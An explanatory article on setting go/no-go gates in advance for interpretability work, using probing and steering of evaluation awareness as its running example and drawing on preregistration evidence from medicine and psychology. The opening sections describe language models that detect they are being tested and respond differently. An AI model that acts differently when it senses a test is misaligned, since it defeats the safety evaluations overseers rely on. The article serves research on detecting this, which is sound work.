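# Go or no-go gates set in advance in interpretability research: from reading a model to steering and deployment

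## What is a go or no-go gate, and what are the stages of an interpretability program?

A go or no-go gate is a decision point between two stages of a program, with a stated rule for advancing, stopping or redirecting. Drug developers, manufacturers and research agencies have used such gates for decades. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model, not only its inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behavior, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in unseen situations. In a program with aims like these, researchers begin by studying a model and eventually rely on their findings. Along the way, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to continue, and a gate sets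 the standard for that decision before the evidence arrives.

### A running example: reading whether a model registers a test

Suppose a team tests a language model to decide whether it is safe to release, and assumes that it will behave the same way with customers. The assumption fails if the model picks up cues that it is being tested and responds differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs mentioned the test too often for the results to mean much. The team would like to detect evaluation awareness even when the outputs don't mention the test.

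A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that each revise them. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but they come without labels. Reading means inferring from activations what a model represents or is about to do, without changing the model. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to infer one property from activations.

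The probe that Heidari and colleagues used is about as simple as a probe gets. It needs 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair share a task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At a given layer, the researchers record the activation *a* at the last token (the last word or word fragment) of each prompt and average the differences:

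v = (1/16) × Σ [ a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt) ]

The vector v, rescaled to length one, is a direction in the space of activations. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with v. The higher the score, the more the activation looks like ordinary use rather than a test.

They then tested the probe on 100 real chat prompts and 100 questions from an honesty benchmark. These were held-out data, which a team keeps unseen until its method and thresholds are fixed. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly drawn chat prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn benchmark question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7.

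That number needs a comparison. A null comparison is the same measurement on something that should show no effect, such as a random direction of equal size. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, ran several on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their probe scored 0.816, random directions 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length 0.584. The length check is more informative, because benchmark questions differ from real chats in many ways unrelated to testing. A positive control checks whether the probe misses real effects, using a case where the effect is known to exist. Here that could be a prompt explicitly labeled as a test. If the probe misses even that, a negative result on subtler prompts is not evidence that the effect is absent.

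### From reading to deployment

Reading takes the fewest resources of any stage and doesn't change the model. It supports only a modest claim. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

The next stage is localization, the search for the layers, components or directions that carry a behavior. In the example, this means testing the probe at each layer. In one 49-billion-parameter model, Heidari and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and roughly chance after that. In other models, the probe fell below chance at several layers. A team that plans to intervene has to know where to do it. The claim that a particular layer carries the signal is also more specific, and easier to refute, than the claim that the signal is somewhere in the model.

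Steering means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. The same researchers scaled v to the average size of the activations, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it at one layer during generation. A second model graded from 0 to 3 how clearly each output showed awareness of a test. Steering toward the test side raised the average grade by about 1.5 points in one model and by only 0.2 in another. This is causal evidence, but it took far more computation than the probe. The researchers did 3,374 steering runs and left out two of the six models because they lacked the computing power. Steering also brought a new risk, because one model returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength.

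The team in the example wants to steer the other way, toward ordinary use, to see how the model behaves when nothing in its activations looks like a test. The grades were already near zero before any steering, so they could fall almost no further. The team would need another measurement to tell whether its steering had worked.

At the deployment stage, people rely on the tool. The team might run its safety tests with steering switched on and release the model based on the results. The claim now has to hold for prompts nobody has collected and for later versions of the model. A mistake that would have made a chart wrong at an earlier stage could now lead the team to release an unsafe model to the public.

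*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combined "representation reading" and "representation control" as two halves of one method. Probes were already common, and other researchers had steered models with difference vectors. The paper also ranked four kinds of evidence. Correlation shows that activity goes along with a concept. Manipulation, which means stimulating or suppressing the activity, shows that it has an effect. Termination, which means removing the activity and measuring what the model loses, shows that it is necessary. Recovery, which means removing the concept completely and then putting back only the identified activity, shows that it is sufficient. The models in that paper are long out of date, but the scheme has lasted. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), presents reading and control as the field's two distinct steps.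 Zou and colleagues warned from the start that what works for reading may not work for control, and Nguyen and colleagues later found that their probe directions did almost nothing when used to steer.

### The parts of a gate

Government funders spell out what a gate consists of so that grant recipients can tell whether they have passed. The US Department of Energy's *Statement of Project Objectives* (2026), a template for funded projects, requires at least one project-wide go/no-go point per budget period, or roughly every 12 to 18 months. Applicants must give specific technical criteria, a date, and a method of verification broken down into "What, How, Who, Where". The template separates gates from milestones, which are due every quarter and may simply record that an activity was completed.

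One of its worked examples is a gate for a glass coating. The table below breaks that gate into seven parts and compares it with a gate that the test-awareness team might write before it begins to steer. The numbers in the team's gate are invented.

| Part | Glass coating, from the Department of Energy | Test-awareness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the coating still work in a large batch on a larger slide? | Does the probe read the signal well enough to justify steering on it? |
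| Measurement | Light transmission, against an uncoated device | AUROC at one layer named beforehand, against random directions and prompt length |
| Threshold | More than 2.0% absolute improvement | At least 0.80, and 0.15 above the best null comparison |
| Sample | Five slides from a 100-liter batch, of which three must pass | 400 held-out prompts from sources that played no part in building the probe |
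| Deadline | Month 12 | Month 3 |
| Decider | The department, on results from a national laboratory | A colleague who did not build the probe |
| Failure branch | Not stated in the example | One further month on other layers with fresh prompts, then stop |

The threshold is the value that the measurement must reach for the method to advance. The team can make two errors at any threshold. A false go advances a method that does not work, and a false stop halts one that would have worked. For a fixed sample, raising the threshold reduces false gos but increases false stops.

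The failure branch is the action a team writes down in advance in case it doesn't pass the gate. It is easy to leave out. The template's milestone table has no column for it, although funding for later budget periods can depend on passing. Without a failure branch, a team that misses its threshold still has to argue about what to do next, when it is least inclined to stop.

### Experiment, funding and deployment

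People use the word "gate" for both minor and major decisions. A minor gate is a pass mark within a single experiment, such as a rule that researchers will skip the steering runs if the probe does no better than random directions. The researchers apply the rule themselves, and wrongly deciding to proceed wastes some computing time.

A manager or funder decides whether to keep funding a line of work, drawing on several experiments and comparing the work with other uses of the money. A probe can meet every technical threshold and still lose its funding because a cheaper method does the same job.

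A false go at the deployment stage mostly harms people outside the team, and how the tool fails matters as well as how often. An AUROC of 0.8 means that the probe ranks one in five pairs of prompts in the wrong order. That may be good enough to justify a steering experiment, but it would be weak grounds for releasing a model. Much confusion comes from treating a pass at the experimental stage as if it settled whether to deploy.

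### Where staged gates came from

Medicine supplies the best-known model for such gates. In 1937, a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 patients. Its maker had not tested it on animals or people. As Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug. The default was still "go", because a company could start selling if regulators had not responded within 60 days. The law did not require "substantial evidence" that a drug works until 1962.

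Drug testing in people now generally has three phases, described in *Phases of an investigation*, part of the US federal regulations (eCFR). In phase 1, investigators give the drug to some 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and what the side effects are. In phase 2, they test whether it works in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred. In phase 3, they give it to up to several thousand people to weigh its overall benefit against its risk. This order saves money because the cheaper trials remove many of the failures before the expensive one. Even so, the US drug regulator (FDA) estimates that only about 25 to 30% of drugs move on from phase 3.

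Robert Cooper, a management scholar at McMaster University, developed the business version. *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented it as a new tool for managing new products. His later overview, *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System*, describes a series of typically five stages, each preceded by a gate that serves as both a quality check and an investment decision. The company Stage-Gate, which promotes the method, lists four possible outcomes at a gate: go, kill, hold and recycle. Hold and recycle are useful because a failed test often means the work should wait or part of it needs repeating.

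Agencies that fund high-risk technology developed a similar practice. George Heilmeier, who directed the US defense research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, left it a list of questions to ask of every proposed program, including what the "mid-term and final 'exams'" would be. In *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, Ranka, a former program manager, reports that the agency's directors readily end or redirect programs that miss their metrics, and that perhaps five or ten in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. Ranka adds that the metrics themselves may change as a program's team learns more about its problem. Congress made the director of ARPA-E, the counterpart agency for energy, legally responsible for assessing programs through technical milestones and terminating those that are not achieving their goals (U.S. Code, *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy*, 2017). The National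 Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) notes that the agency's program directors are obliged to recommend such terminations.

In most of these settings, someone other than the person doing the work decides whether it passes the gate. An interpretability team that sets gates for its own experiments may have no such person, so it needs another way to apply its gates just as strictly.

### Preregistration

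One way is to preregister the plan, which means recording hypotheses, measurements and decision rules, with a date that can be checked, before anyone sees the data. Binney, Smith and colleagues, in *Practical Routes to Preregistration*, stress that the record must also be persistent, so that nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. In the lightest form, researchers upload a plan to a public repository, where no one reviews its substance. In the strictest form, the Registered Report, a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins and commits in principle to publishing the results whatever they are. Preregistration also has roots in medicine, where the first trial registries were meant to help doctors and patients find ongoing trials. Their value against biased reporting became clear later.

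Preregistration suits confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis, better than exploratory work, which looks for one. Much of the running example so far has been exploratory. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and picked the best from each dataset by its AUROC on a single benchmark. The top score was 0.829. Searching like this is fine, and they went on to try the selected probes on other datasets, but the highest of 480 scores tends to overstate how well that probe performs. In a confirmatory test, they would choose one probe, one layer and one threshold beforehand, then run the test once on fresh prompts.

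A gate doesn't have to be preregistered. The glass-coating gate binds the project even if it is never published, and a preregistered study may lead to no decision. A registered plan can still be changed. Binney and colleagues repeat the phrase "a plan not a prison" and ask authors to report each deviation with a reason. An amendment is a dated, disclosed change to the plan. Goalpost moving is a change to the standard of success, made after seeing results, that changes the verdict. Suppose the team in the example set its threshold at 0.80 and the probe scored 0.74. The team would be moving the goalposts if someone then pointed out that published probes for the same property had cleared 0.7, and the team agreed that 0.7 had been the right threshold all along and began the steering work.

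## What goes wrong when the standard is set after the results are in?

When the team lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.7, anyone with the original plan could see the change. A team that never wrote down a threshold, a layer or a metric can look at its results, choose the measurement that seems fairest, and conclude that the method passed, without noticing that it has fitted the standard to the results.

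Psychologists have studied this problem closely because many of their published findings failed to replicate. Simmons and colleagues showed in 2011 how ordinary choices about collecting and analyzing data can turn noise into a statistically significant result. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Exploiting those choices is called p-hacking. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calls it inevitable when a researcher hopes for a particular result, the right analysis is ambiguous, and the plan doesn't specify which one to use.

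Interpretability teams usually want their method to work, and they usually have several reasonable ways to test it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice between probabilities and logits (the raw scores behind those probabilities) can change which components of a model look most important. A team can't do much about wanting its method to work, but it can specify choices like this one in its plan before it sees the results.

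A researcher can also keep the analysis and change the hypothesis. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing in 1998, for hypothesizing after the results are known. Suppose the team steers its model toward ordinary use and sees no change in how often the outputs mention a test, but notices that the model refuses fewer requests. If the team then writes a paper as though it had set out to study refusals, readers will mistake a chance observation for a successful prediction. The observation may be worth following up, but the team would need new data, because it can't test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it.

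Outcome switching is the form of this problem best known from medicine. A clinical trial has a primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the treatment worked. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 review, counts it as switching when investigators drop the registered primary outcome, add a new one, replace it with a secondary outcome, or change when they measure it. An interpretability team would be switching outcomes if it registered a grader's score as its gate and then reported a count of test-related words instead.

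### The arithmetic of many tries

At the 5% level, a useless method has a 95% chance of failing any one test. The chance that it passes at least one of ten independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With twenty tests the chance is 64%, and with fifty it is 92%.

Steering experiments can quickly involve hundreds of comparisons. If a team steers a model at each of 32 layers, with 5 steering strengths, and scores the outputs on 3 metrics, it has 32 × 5 × 3 = 480 combinations. Even if steering has no effect, the team should expect 480 × 0.05 = 24 significant results at a significance threshold of 0.05.

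The 480 tries aren't independent, since neighboring layers have similar activations and all three metrics score the same outputs. The expected number of false positives is still 24, because expected values add up whether or not the tests are related. But the false positives would cluster, so many experiments would produce only a few and some would produce a whole block at adjacent layers and doses. The team could easily mistake a block spanning eight layers for eight separate confirmations of the effect, when all eight results came from the same accident.

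This can happen without anyone hiding anything or even running all 480 combinations. A team might try five layers, see a promising result at the fifth, and stop. If the team would have tried more layers after a disappointing result at the fifth, its chance of a false positive was well above 5%.

A fixed threshold does little to stop useless methods from passing a gate if the team can choose what to test and measure after seeing the results. For example, the rule "advance if the effect is significant at the 5% level" passes 5% of useless methods when the team names one layer, one dose and one metric beforehand. Most useless methods will pass the same rule if the team can pick the layer, dose and metric afterward.

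More data would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't solve the problem of choosing a metric after seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely social media posts spread. With the same dataset and type of model, researchers could report nearly 100% accuracy at predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts, or report that they explained about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Very few posts get ten reposts, so always guessing "no" would also be highly accurate. Both figures are correct and neither is due to chance, so a researcher who saw both before choosing a metric could report only the accuracy and claim success without stating anything false.

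### Results before and after registration

In medicine, investigators now use public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov to declare which outcomes they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares trials published before and after ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

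In 12 of the 25 later trials, some cardiovascular measurement other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, about half could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin are clear that this can't prove registration caused the drop. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. They found that a similar share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparison treatments probably weren't the reason. But routine heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of the trials.

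Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials on their list received their first funding before 2000, so many of the investigators probably registered partway through. They could no longer pick an outcome after seeing the final results, but not all of them had committed to one before collecting data.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compares 71 Registered Reports in psychology, which journals accept in principle before the results exist, with 152 randomly chosen ordinary psychology papers from roughly the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Replications of doubtful findings don't seem to explain most of this gap, because when an earlier version of the paper left out direct replications, the figure for Registered Reports rose only to 50%.

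The 96% is hard to believe whatever one thinks of Registered Reports. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science. Researchers commonly plan for an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, so they would miss one effect in five even if all their hypotheses were true. If 96% of the results in a literature are positive, failures must be missing from it, unless its studies are far more sensitive than usual.

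It's less clear how much of the gap the format caused. Nobody assigned researchers to Registered Reports at random, and some may choose the format because they expect a null result and want it published. The format also makes it harder for researchers to change their analysis and stops journals from rejecting a paper because its results are dull, and Scheel and colleagues can't separate these two effects. A team that sets gates for its own work would get only the first benefit, so the difference between 96% and 44% is a poor guide to what it should expect.

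Preregistration without a journal's review of the plan seems to go along with a smaller difference. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024. Among those with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of preregistered papers and about 57% of the rest. A likely reason for the small gap is that, of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered either a different hypothesis or none.

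The level of detail in a preregistration may also matter. Hilda Bastian (2024), in *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, reports on a study of randomized trials in economics by Abel Brodeur and colleagues. Preregistered trials showed as many signs of p-hacking as the others, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to show fewer. This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier ones, since researchers who write full plans may be more careful in general. Still, the finding is consistent with the count of 480 combinations, because a registration that names only a topic and a sample size leaves nearly all of them open.

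### Do researchers keep to their registered plans?

Published studies often depart from their registered plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 audits, nearly all of them in medicine, and estimates that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one primary outcome that differed from the plan. Results varied so much between audits that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. Only 4% to 19% of the studies with a discrepancy disclosed one, although that estimate comes from a much smaller group of audits.

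Some of these changes were surely harmless. Where auditors could judge the direction, 49% to 66% of the discrepancies favored a significant result. That range includes an even split, so it is weaker evidence of deliberate attempts to rescue a result than the headline rates might suggest. But auditors often can't see the outcomes that a paper left out, so they may be missing the worst cases.

The results in psychology are no better, though the sample is small. Bastian describes an audit by Aline Claesen and colleagues of the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only 3 had either followed the plan completely or reported every deviation. Fourteen included analyses that weren't in the plan, and only 3 of those 14 disclosed this. The audit counted even very minor departures, so the figure of 3 in 27 looks worse than it is.

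Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tried to correct misreporting as it happened. They compared the investigators' plans with the published reports of all 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, but 58 of the trials still needed a correction. The papers added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

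The researchers sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which published the letters it received, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results. All five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to report and explain such changes.

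Goldacre and colleagues also changed their own plan. Near the end, they added two outcomes that weren't in the protocol. This was a proper amendment because they disclosed it, which took one sentence in the paper.

A registered plan does little if nobody compares it with the results. Giving people the plan may not be enough either. In a trial mentioned in the 2023 review, researchers sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, and it made no measurable difference. Checking is also slow. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial. An interpretability team can check faster than a medical journal if its gate is one number at one named layer. A colleague can then do the check in minutes, and the team can name that colleague in the plan.

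### A retracted paper about rigor

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how to make findings in the social and behavioral sciences replicate. They had tested 16 new findings in large, preregistered studies with open methods. The Center for Open Science reported in *the reforms are working* that the replicated effects were 97% as large as the originals. The center promotes preregistration, and its executive director co-wrote the paper.

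In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that the project was originally designed to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists investigate them, not to study replicability. They also found that the project's authors had not preregistered their analyses of replicability, although they stated in their paper that they had.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. Among other problems, its notice cited "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Jessica Hullman, one of the reviewers in the investigation, wrote about it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The paper said that preregistrations of the pilot studies also existed, but Hullman had searched for them and found only a handful.

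*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes the researchers behind the retracted 2023 paper as saying, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They planned to submit a new manuscript to the journal, but they still thought the paper answered their original question. In their view, effects shrink because of poor research practices, so a study of whether effects shrink under good practices is also a study of replicability. Even if their reasoning is right, the paper presented its central analyses as preregistered, and readers had to sort through the project's public files to learn otherwise.

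The retracted paper had not preregistered the analysis across studies, which supported its main claim. The retraction doesn't show that preregistration is useless or that the 16 findings are false. An interpretability program could easily repeat the mistake by registering every probe and steering run but never writing down how it would combine the results to decide whether to advance.

### Where machine learning and interpretability stand

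Machine learning has its own safeguard, the held-out test set, but it works only once. If researchers look at their test score, adjust the model and test again, the second score is no longer a fair estimate of how the model will do on new data. Hofman and colleagues proposed that researchers register twice to prevent this. Before training a model, researchers would record the question, the outcome to predict, the features, the data split, the metrics and the baselines. They would register again before opening the test set.

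Hofman and colleagues then had machine learning researchers use the template on a practice problem, and interviewed them. Several might have reported biased results if they hadn't followed it. The interviews show how easily competent people make such mistakes, but not whether using the template would improve published work. The template suits probes, which are predictive models. Steering is closer to a clinical trial, because the team intervenes and measures what changes. A steering study would therefore also need to register the dose and the primary outcome.

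Aaron Scher considered a registry specifically for AI safety in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their protocols in advance, and a linked journal would guarantee publication whatever the result. Others could then avoid repeating failed experiments. But Scher doubted it would work. Capable reviewers might have better uses for their time, some safety research is private, and a failed experiment is uninformative if the people running it weren't competent. The registry could also commit researchers to publishing something dangerous. Scher concluded that the idea was probably not worth it, and preferred cheaper steps such as small grants for writing up negative results.

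Most of these objections apply to a public registry, not to preregistration itself. A team can put a dated plan in a repository and keep it private until the work is done, without involving a journal. It would lose the benefit of telling other researchers about failures, but it would still commit itself to the plan in advance.

More recent proposals focus on checking work after publication. Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for them to be compared. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors. They want the guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision,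 partly so that nobody mistakes a completed checklist for good research.

A platform like this could catch many of the errors that Lan and colleagues list, such as showing only favorable examples or omitting a random baseline. Replication on new prompts would also expose many of the false positives among 480 tries, but only after extra work. Reviewers would find outcome switching harder to detect. Goldacre and colleagues could identify it in 58 trials because the investigators had left dated plans. Without a dated plan, a reviewer can't tell whether a steering paper reports the metric the team first chose or one it switched to later.

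## Does success at reading a model predict success at steering it?

Suppose the team in the running example registers its plan, tests its probe once on fresh prompts, and scores 0.85 at the layer it named. The team has passed its reading gate, so it starts steering. But the score shows only that the activations at that layer contain information about testing. For steering to work, later layers must also use this information, and the team's edit must be strong enough and in the right place to change the result.

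*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that locating a learned fact in a language model by causal tracing did not predict where changes to the model's weights would succeed. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the model's input and then restore the original activations one place at a time, to see which restoration brings back the right answer. Interpretability researchers used to check a localization by editing the model at the suggested place and seeing whether its behavior changed. The paper pointed out that a successful edit doesn't show that the place was necessary or the best one available. The study tested permanent weight edits, so it left open whether localization predicts steering.

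### Sign errors in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines that question using a sign error. Asked for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, Qwen-2.5-72B multiplied everything correctly but wrote one minus where the rule requires a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83. Because a single token causes the failure, the researchers could examine the model just before it wrote that token.

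The study collected sign errors, and correct answers for comparison, from five open models working on determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied. It used a discovery batch of 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the steering direction and the pass marks, and kept another 2,253 cases as held-out data.

The errors were located with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. It shows which sign the model would write if it had to answer from that layer, and by how many logits that sign leads the other. In each of the ten combinations of model and task, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70% to 100% of the errors that were clear enough to locate.

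For steering, they subtracted the output weights for "+" from those for "−" and rescaled the result to get a direction d of length one. Then, at two late layers in each model, they replaced the layer's output h with

h − α (h · d) d

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of h that lies along d. With α = 3, the strongest standard dose, it replaces that part with one twice as large that points toward plus. The table shows the effect of this dose on held-out cases where the model had written a minus. The column on late peaks combines both batches.

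| Model | Determinant errors that peaked late | Determinant errors flipped | Integration errors flipped | Correct minus signs broken (determinants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) | 70 of 93 (75%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) | 2 of 137 (1%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) | 74 of 76 (97%) |
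| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 49 of 123 (40%) |

Phi-4 had the highest share of late peaks on determinants and a 100% share on integration. It was also the hardest model to steer on both tasks. Gemma had the lowest share on determinants and the highest flip rate.

The flips came from the chosen direction, since a random direction of equal size flipped only 1 of 923 errors across both batches. The 93% for Llama is uncertain because it is based on only 14 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as two in three.

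All ten combinations were well localized, so the study can't show whether steering would have gone worse with poor localization. It does show that good localization isn't enough for steering to succeed.

The last column shows that the same edit that corrected Llama's wrong minus signs also broke 74 of its 76 correct ones. It changed none of Llama's 54 correct plus signs on determinants. The direction evidently represents "minus" and doesn't distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones. A gate that counted only corrected errors would have passed Llama easily, even though the edit ruins almost every correct answer with a minus at that point.

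Agarwal and colleagues also replayed each solution up to the sign and checked only which sign came next. They couldn't score complete solutions at scale, partly because solutions steered at high doses often ended without a readable answer. The flip rates are therefore little evidence of how useful the steering would be in practice.

### Why steering failed on Phi-4

In follow-up work on the discovery batch, the researchers found two differences between Phi-4 and the other models. One was the margin, or the wrong sign's lead. On determinants, Phi-4's median margin was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and less for Mistral. Steering cut Phi-4's margin to a little under 60% of its original size, which still leaves the wrong sign about 10 logits ahead for a typical error.

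The other difference was redundancy. About fifteen of Phi-4's layers pushed toward the written sign. On determinants, the two that the researchers steered supplied only 19% of the total push from layers of that type. Even when they replaced the outputs of all fifteen with their averages, the lead fell by just 1.34 logits.

Networks can also undo an edit, which researchers call self-repair. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering at layer 9 did not change the model's behavior, even though probes worked about as well there as anywhere. Probes at later layers showed that the edit had taken effect and then faded within a few layers. Steering across a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

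These properties don't yet predict the outcome of steering well enough for a team to skip the steering test. Qwen's small discovery batch on integration had a median margin of 17.3 logits, close to Phi-4's on determinants, yet steering flipped 40% of Qwen's held-out integration errors. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that steering works better on layers that always push toward minus than on layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their own results fit this poorly, because Llama's late layers amplify the chosen sign and Llama had the highest flip rate.

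The effect of disabling layers didn't reliably predict whether steering would work either. Disabling several of Mistral's layers together reduced its average lead on held-out errors by only about 0.3 logits, yet steering worked well on that model.

In Phi-4, strong steering (α = 12) of a single layer did flip 12 of 57 determinant errors and, at a different layer, 29 of 40 integration errors. On integration, the average push from steering was larger than any margin in the batch. These flips show that the direction has a causal effect on the sign, but they fall far short of precise control.

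### What registering the Phi-4 prediction protects

Agarwal and colleagues registered six predictions per model, with pass marks, before they computed any held-out results for that model. They withdrew one pass mark before measuring anything. Of the remaining 29 predictions, 23 passed. Four of the six failures came from Gemma, where the registered layers were not the best ones. The researchers still scored these predictions as registered. The Gemma flip rates in the table, however, are weaker evidence than those in the other rows because they come from a different pair of layers, which was identified from the held-out data, according to the paper's scorecard.

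On September 15, 2026, the researchers registered a prediction that steering would fail on Phi-4, flipping at most 10% of its held-out errors. It flipped 4%. When they registered this, they had already studied Phi-4's discovery data and had held-out results from at least one other model. The registration therefore shows that they didn't pick the layers, the dose or the pass mark to suit Phi-4's held-out results, and that the failure holds on new cases. It doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the failure from the localization alone and, according to the paper, localization can't be used to predict which model steering will fail on.

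The pass marks also varied between models. The prediction for Gemma was that steering would flip at least 5% of errors, while the prediction for Phi-4 was that it would flip no more than 10%. A flip rate of 7% would have met both pass marks, counting as evidence that steering works in Gemma and that it doesn't work in Phi-4. Neither model's result fell in the range where the two overlap, so the inconsistency did no harm, but a team that writes gates for several models should use the same definition of "steerable" for all of them.

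### Are the best layer and direction for reading also best for steering?

Many teams steer at the layer where a probe works best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer, they measured how accurately a probe recognized emotions. They also steered the model toward an emotion at that layer and used a separate classifier to measure how much the emotion increased in the model's writing.

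The best layers for reading and steering were, respectively, 27 and 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 25 and 15 in Phi-4-Multimodal, and 10 and 19 in MiniCPM-o. The gaps of 7, 10 and 9 layers all exceeded the threshold of 5 that the researchers had registered. At Qwen's best reading layer, steering toward joy raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction.

The paper's headline 26-fold difference in steering effect compares one layer with four layers steered together. Steering at layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of steering at layer 27, and even that ratio is unreliable because the smaller effect was close to zero.

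Layers that were better for reading tended to be somewhat better for steering. The researchers had registered a correlation below 0.30 between reading and steering across layers as a second way to establish that the two were separate, but the correlations were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36.

MiniCPM's best reading layer came before its best steering layer, the reverse of the order in the other two models. Also unlike the other two, it showed no detectable effect when steered toward joy at four layers together, so the location of its steering peak may not mean much.

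Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, held the layer fixed and varied the direction. They worked with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, and used a family of directions given by

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how much activations vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. This helps a probe because that variation blurs the two classes together. When λ is very large, w is the difference between the two averages, which is how the test-awareness probe in the running example was built.

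Stronger steering usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at equal side effects. They set the steering strength for each direction so that the model's predictions on unrelated sentences changed by the same fixed amount.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between averages scored only 0.60 to 0.89. But when steering truthfulness, the best probe direction had just 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between averages. The criterion set in advance was that the best steering directions should be at least as close to the difference between averages as the best probes were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

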